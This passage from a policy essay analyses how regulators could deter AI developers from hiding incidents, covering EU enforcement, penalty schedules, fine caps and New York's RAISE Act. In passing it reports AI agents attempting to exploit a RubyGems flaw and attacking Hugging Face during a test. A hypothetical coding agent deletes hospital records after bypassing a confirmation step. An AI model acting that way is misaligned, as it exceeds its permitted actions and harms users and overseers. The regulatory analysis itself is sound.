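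The Commission has been less restrained in public. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred that regulators not keep repeating such threats, but one reminder in answer to a journalist's question probably does little harm. The harm would be greater if the Commission came to rely on threats it could not carry out.

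A recall would disrupt the European businesses and public bodies that use these companies' models, and recent EU fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump. The Office therefore needs to be willing to use intermediate measures. Several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to support the full set of steps, from evaluations to fines and market removal. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it. That capacity matters more for disclosure, because the Office must be able to tell a complete answer from a partial one before it can decide whether to escalate.

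The Commission should also judge each company separately, on what it did, when deciding whether to escalate. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems and the wiki is no reason to treat Anthropic more severely, and Anthropic's announcement does not show that it disclosed everything. If the Commission opens investigations before it finishes assessing the replies, developers may conclude that the quality of their answers made no difference. Preparing a case during the assessment is sensible, but the Commission should wait until the assessment is finished before deciding whether to open it.

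### Legal doubt and a first failure

A developer that reads an unclear duty narrowly may be making an honest mistake. The Commission offered guidance for high-risk systems but not for models, so it is partly responsible for the confusion. Article 101 also allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. If the Court of Justice cancelled the Commission's first fine, developers would take the next threat of a fine less seriously.

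But legal doubt already lowers the expected fine for not reporting. Suppose a developer has a 0.2 chance of being caught, faces a €30 million fine, and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the courts would find it had a duty to report. Its expected fine for not reporting is 0.2 × 0.5 × €30 million = €3 million, compared with €6 million if the duty were clear. If the Commission also halves the fine because the law is unclear, the expected fine falls to €1.5 million. The developer would then benefit twice from the same doubt, and would have a reason to keep the law unclear.

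Developers that are unsure whether they must report an incident can also easily file a report stating that they do not think the Act requires it. The EPA gives US firms similar advice. Companies that signed the Code have even less excuse for staying silent about a cyberattack, because they accepted a category that covers it. The Code is voluntary, though, so breaking one of its commitments is not automatically an infringement of the Act.

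Doubt about whether Article 55 requires a report should lower the sanction for a first failure to report, but only if the developer corrects it. The Commission could ask for the missing report by a fixed date and waive the fine if the report is complete. It would then get the information without first having to prove that the developer was obliged to provide it. It should also publish its interpretation of Article 55, so that a developer that fails to report the same kind of incident a year later cannot claim the rule was unclear.

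The reduction should not cover false or incomplete answers. A developer can openly dispute whether the Office has authority over its tests, but uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident does not make it harder to answer a factual question truthfully.

The RubyGems case is also harder because the incident happened in May, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission could argue that the duty to report already existed and that the failure to report continued after 2 August, but this would add another untested argument to a weak case. It would do better to ask OpenAI for a full account and check it against the researchers' evidence. If OpenAI knew that its agents had tried to exploit a flaw and told the Office otherwise, the Commission could penalise the misleading answer without proving that the original incident was serious.

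## A penalty schedule for AI developers

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had told AI developers how much more it would cost them to hide an incident than to report it. A regulator can tell them in advance by publishing its usual response to each kind of disclosure failure. The schedule below is an illustration that no regulator has adopted, and most of the evidence behind it comes from industries where outsiders can see incidents more easily than in AI.

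| Failure | First response | If it happens again | Way back | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Warning if the firm reports before anyone else does; otherwise a daily fine | Higher daily fine and more frequent inspection | A year of punctual reports that match outside records | The 15-minute rule after Sago; the Clean Air Act |
| Misclassified | Correction and refiling, with no fine | Fine, if the regulator had already corrected the same mistake | The firm rechecks its past incidents, and a sample shows no further errors | The EPA's advice to report when unsure; the unclear EU duty |
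| Partial | Request for the missing facts by a fixed date; fine if the firm knew them | Outside investigation, and certification of each report by a named executive | Corrected reports that agree with the firm's logs | Cruise |
| False | Warning if the firm corrects it unprompted; otherwise a fine near the maximum and an outside investigation | Limits on deployment, and prosecution of anyone who lied | The investigator confirms that the record is now complete | Upper Big Branch; Cruise |
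| Obstructive | Court order to hand over the evidence, with a daily fine | Limits on deployment until the firm complies | The firm hands over the evidence and lodges its logs with an outside custodian for two years | Upper Big Branch; California's dispute with OpenAI |

The schedule applies only to the disclosure failure. The regulator would deal with the incident itself in a separate order. The California DMV did not separate the two when it suspended Cruise.

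Suppose the developer whose coding agent wiped a hospital's appointments reports the incident on day 40, 25 days late. If nobody else has told the regulator, the developer gets a warning. If the hospital has already complained, the developer pays a fine of $20,000 for each day late, or $500,000 in total. If the report also omits that the agent bypassed a confirmation step, the regulator asks for the missing facts and checks whether anyone at the company knew them. If the developer leaves a similar gap in its next report, it gets an outside investigation.

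A failure would count as repeated if the firm had failed in the same way within the previous three years, the period the EPA uses for repeat violations at a single facility. The regulator would count contested findings provisionally, because Massey and other mine operators kept violations off their records by contesting citations. It would give only one warning for each kind of failure, because the Upper Big Branch mine improved after a warning letter and then got worse again.

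The provision for letting firms regain the regulator's trust has the weakest support. Harrington's model predicts that firms under close scrutiny will comply only if compliance can get them out of it, and the Texas refinery did get out through investment. But where inspectors in New South Wales were on good terms with mine managers, trust had never been lost, so their case doesn't show whether it can be regained. General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business before anyone could see whether its reporting had improved.

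### Steps other than fines

An outside investigation is most useful when the firm doesn't control it. Cruise and General Motors hired the lawyers who investigated Cruise, and OpenAI commissioned the independent report on its agents. Under the schedule, the developer would still pay for the investigation, but the regulator would choose the investigator, set the questions and decide what to publish.

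SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no specific power to order such an investigation. The Institute for Law and AI has proposed letting the office compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, bring in its own outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish the findings. Developers would also have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The proposals appear on the same page as the institute's essay on the equivalent European duty, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

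Evidence, especially from US mines, supports more frequent inspections more strongly than larger fines. Extra random inspections in Gujarat did little, so regulators should direct most of the extra visits to firms that have already failed to disclose something.

Certification would give one executive a personal reason to find out what the engineers know. Cruise left its first federal report to a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging. The Upper Big Branch prosecutions suggest that a signed statement would also be easier to test in court. The Institute for Law & AI has urged technical staff at AI companies to press their employers for a process to certify the accuracy of their reports. Executives may sign without reading, so the certificate should name the engineers they consulted. Fear of prosecution could also make executives as guarded as mine managers became after Gretley, but the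 regulator can reduce that fear by penalising executives only for statements they knew were false.

A regulator can also limit deployment in stages. It could stop a developer from signing new customers, delay its next model or restrict what its agents may do without human approval. California's suspension of Cruise was likewise partial. For AI developers, the limits may need to cover internal use of their models too, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

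### What a capped fine can deter

A cap on fines limits how strongly they can encourage developers to report their own violations. If reporting brings no fine but costs the developer D in other ways, the developer will report when D ≤ pF, where p is the detection probability and F is the maximum fine. With a $1 million cap and a detection probability of 0.3, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs the developer no more than $300,000.

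This assumes that the fine is the developer's only cost of being caught. If exposure also costs the developer D, the condition becomes D ≤ p(F + D), or D ≤ pF/(1 − p), and the limit rises to about $430,000. The table gives both limits at a detection probability of 0.3.

| Maximum fine | Limit if the fine is the only cost of being caught | Limit if exposure also costs D |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, and a first violation in New York) | $300,000 | $430,000 |
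| $3 million (later violations in New York) | $900,000 | $1.3 million |
| $15 million (3 percent of a $500 million turnover) | $4.5 million | $6.4 million |
| $600 million (3 percent of a $20 billion turnover) | $180 million | $257 million |

A fixed cap matters less as a developer grows. A $1 million cap is 0.2 percent of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of $500 million, but 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. The larger company probably also has more business to lose by reporting. With a cap of 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU, reporting is worthwhile for a company of either size if it costs less than 0.9 percent of turnover (3 percent × 0.3).

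Turnover is still an imperfect basis for a fine. A search or retail company with a small AI division could face a maximum fine vastly disproportionate to that division, while a start-up with huge computing bills and few sales would face a low one.

Better detection helps more than the first column shows. If exposure also costs the firm D, raising the detection probability from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the limit under a $1 million cap from $430,000 to $9 million, because a firm that hides the incident will then probably lose the business anyway.

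A regulator with a low cap on fines can also use non-monetary sanctions to make up the difference. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million. If the probability of detection is 0.3, being caught has to cost the developer about $66.7 million to deter concealment. Lost business accounts for $20 million of this and the fine for $1 million, leaving $45.7 million. If each day's delay to its next model costs the developer $5 million, a delay of just over nine days would be enough.

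A cap can also weaken a daily fine. At $20,000 a day, the fine for a late report reaches a $1 million cap in 50 days, and a firm that still hasn't reported then faces no further fine. Legislators could solve this by treating each day as a separate violation, as US vehicle safety law does.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These penalties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's cap stays at $1 million even for repeat violations, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

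The maximum penalties were originally ten times as high. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She had already agreed changes with the legislature because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which cut the maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At a detection probability of 0.3, the original fines would have made reporting worthwhile for a developer that stood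 to lose up to $3 million by reporting, or up to $9 million if it had already committed a violation.

The Act's deadline is stricter than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so a slow internal investigation is less of an excuse for reporting late. Members of the public can also report incidents, which should make concealment riskier. The state will keep developers' reports out of public-records requests, so developers have less to lose by filing them.

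The rules on incomplete reports are weaker. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to. The federal crash-reporting order, by contrast, required Cruise to file updates. The first report also needs little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that fails to file the statement, or to correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. This gives the state a legal basis for stopping an unregistered developer, but not one that has registered and then hidden an incident. A legislature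 could cover that case by making registration depend on complete incident reports.

The state was still preparing to enforce the Act in late 2026. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office opened registration on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting. StateScoop describes a discussion draft of a federal bill that would override these laws.

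### Protection for firms that report

Some proposals would reward firms for disclosing incidents. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a "safe harbor", like the one in aviation, that would protect a firm from sanctions when it reports an incident. It also describes a softer version that the European AI Office could adopt through guidance. The Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

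A safe harbor is most valuable where the fine for the incident itself could be large. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could avoid a fine of up to €600 million. Under California's cap, it would save at most $1 million per violation, which is small beside the other costs of reporting a serious incident. The softer version is also hard to apply, because the AI Office can't tell whether a developer has reported all its incidents unless it has another way of finding them.

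The main objection is that a firm could harm people, confess and pay nothing. New York's Act avoids part of this problem because its reporting duties do not limit anyone's rights or remedies under other laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). A victim who could already sue a developer can therefore still sue after it reports.

In an article that the Institute for Law & AI has also published, the law professor Gabriel Weil and the New Jersey legislator Andrew Macurdy argue that a developer should be liable for harmful conduct by its AI, however careful the developer was, if no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent. This would give developers more reason both to prevent incidents and to hide them.

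Suppose an incident causes $10 million of damage and the victims will learn about it only if the developer reports it or someone exposes it. Reporting costs the developer $10 million in compensation. If the chance of exposure is 30%, staying silent costs it only $3 million on average. To make reporting worthwhile, the fine for concealment would have to be at least $23.3 million on top of compensation, more than 23 times California's cap. A court could have the same effect by awarding the victims of a concealed incident three and a third times their losses.

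A full safe harbor suits near misses better, since there is no victim to compensate and the regulator often has no other way to learn of them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend a similar division in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and let firms report lesser harms voluntarily, because broad or vague duties can discourage firms or flood the regulator with poor reports.

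For incidents that caused harm, a regulator could waive its fine if the firm reported promptly and fully. The firm would still have to compensate victims and fix the fault. The waiver should not cover a firm that knowingly took the risk or keeps reporting the same fault without fixing it, because such a firm could rely on reporting to avoid fines instead of preventing harm.

### Escalation in practice

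Regulators may find a schedule like this hard to follow. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition law, had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation, and how they had responded. They found little evidence that the ACCC practised tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A more restorative approach, based on dialogue and repairing harm, improved attitudes without changing behaviour.

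This is weak support for escalation, but regulators seldom use the strategy, so the test couldn't show much effect. Both results matter for AI incidents, because a regulator needs firms to change their behaviour when it can check their reports, but has to rely on their attitudes when it can't. Parker and Nielsen (2011) found more support for responsive regulation in a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, although only a minority of those businesses saw the ACCC as responsive.

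Inspectors can also misjudge how they come across. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009) used observations, interviews and a survey to study how inspectors applied the theory. Inspectors treated comparable cases differently, and obstacles often kept them from using the style best suited to a case. Businesses also tended to see the inspectors as more coercive than they meant to be. In the repeated game, a firm that mistakes a flexible response for a punitive one may retaliate by hiding its next incident.

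A published schedule could help with the first and last of these problems. Two officials with the same facts would start from the same row, and they could use each letter to tell the firm which step it had reached and what would lead to the next. The schedule would not help an official who lacks the time or authority to take the right step. It should also leave staff to judge whom to inspect, because that judgement was valuable in Gujarat.

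Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, found a political obstacle to the ACCC's enforcement against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Parker interviewed 37 ACCC staff and 21 specialist lawyers about the agency's enforcement in general, and examined four cases that people on all sides considered among its most successful. Even in these cases, the fines were often too small. One cartel's estimated profits were more than twice its penalties, and another's were more than 50 times its penalties.

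The investigation and the publicity hurt companies more than the fines did. The transport company TNT settled with the ACCC in a single afternoon for A$6 million, after the ACCC had first asked for A$23 million. An insider said that the weekly newspaper stories and the drain on managers' time were reason enough to settle. If an AI regulator's fines are capped at $1 million, an investigation may therefore be a larger penalty than the fine. But investigations will discourage reporting if candid firms get the same treatment as secretive ones. The regulator could give a firm that reports promptly a short, confidential review with a fixed list of questions.

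Parker describes a "deterrence trap", in which a fine is either too small to deter a company or so large that the company can't pay it without hurting employees and creditors. A regulator can escape this trap by adding publicity and moral criticism to a modest fine. But if politicians and the public don't regard the offence as serious, this leads to the second trap Parker describes, the "compliance trap". Gunningham and Sinclair saw it in the New South Wales mines, where companies lobbied against rules they thought unfair.

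Parker thought only outside political support could resolve the compliance trap. New York's reduced penalties and the proposals to override state laws suggest that this support is uncertain for AI, although StateScoop reports that James had joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI rules. An AI regulator might at least avoid losing support if its first large case concerned a deliberate lie, which most people would recognise as wrong, rather than a disputed definition.

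The regulator also needs to check its own results. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) argues that regulators should respond to other factors besides a firm's attitude, including how well the regulatory system itself performs. If outside researchers keep finding incidents that no developer reported, the regulator should change the schedule even if every firm it deals with seems cooperative.

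### Few firms, large harms and weak rules

AI regulators will supervise only a few large developers, while the studies of nursing homes and polluters covered hundreds or thousands of sites. With so few cases, a regulator can't use averages to find out which penalties work, and its staff may become too close to the companies. Having few developers also helps, because each one expects to deal with the regulator again and will notice how it treats the others. The regulator can also examine every developer's logs instead of a sample, if it has enough staff. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon's investment in the developer Anthropic alone was $4 billion. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, which should narrow the gap.

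Governments may also be unwilling to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on. Delaying the release of a model that nobody uses yet would be easier and could still cost the developer far more than a fine, so it gives the regulator a credible penalty short of withdrawal. Delay works less well against a developer that has no release planned or uses its most dangerous models only internally. The regulator would then have to restrict internal use, which is harder to check from outside.

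A more serious objection is that some incidents could be too harmful for a regulator to start gently. The schedule's mild first steps are for minor or honest failures to disclose, and they shouldn't delay an emergency order to contain the danger. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes immediate escalation, without waiting for confirmed harm, if a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone copies its weights out of the developer's control, or if the developer loses control of it. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

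Gomez and colleagues consider this approach justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. A developer that knowingly hid an incident meeting these conditions would start near the top of the schedule. But a penalty cannot undo a catastrophe, and the threat of punishment may not deter a company that does not expect to survive. Preventing the first such incident requires safety rules and inspections beforehand.

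Weak rules can also make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Both spend money on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The developer moves first, so it can anticipate what the law will require of the specialist.

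In a model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make a product less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without regulation the developer would bring safety to 4 and the specialist would raise it to 6. If the law requires the specialist to reach 5, the developer can stop at 2, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist then spends more than before but stops at 5. In the model, this can't happen if the regulator sets a minimum only for the developer. Suitably strong standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other will do its share.

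The model concerns safety standards, not incident reports, and assumes penalties are strict enough to make companies comply. "Weak" in the model therefore describes an undemanding standard, which is a different problem from New York's or California's low fines. But developers could shift the burden of reporting in a similar way. If only the company that sold the coding agent to the hospital had to report the deletion, the developer of the underlying AI model would have less reason to keep the logs that could explain it. The schedule should therefore apply to that developer even when another company sells the product, and the developer should have to keep those logs and share them with the seller after an incident.
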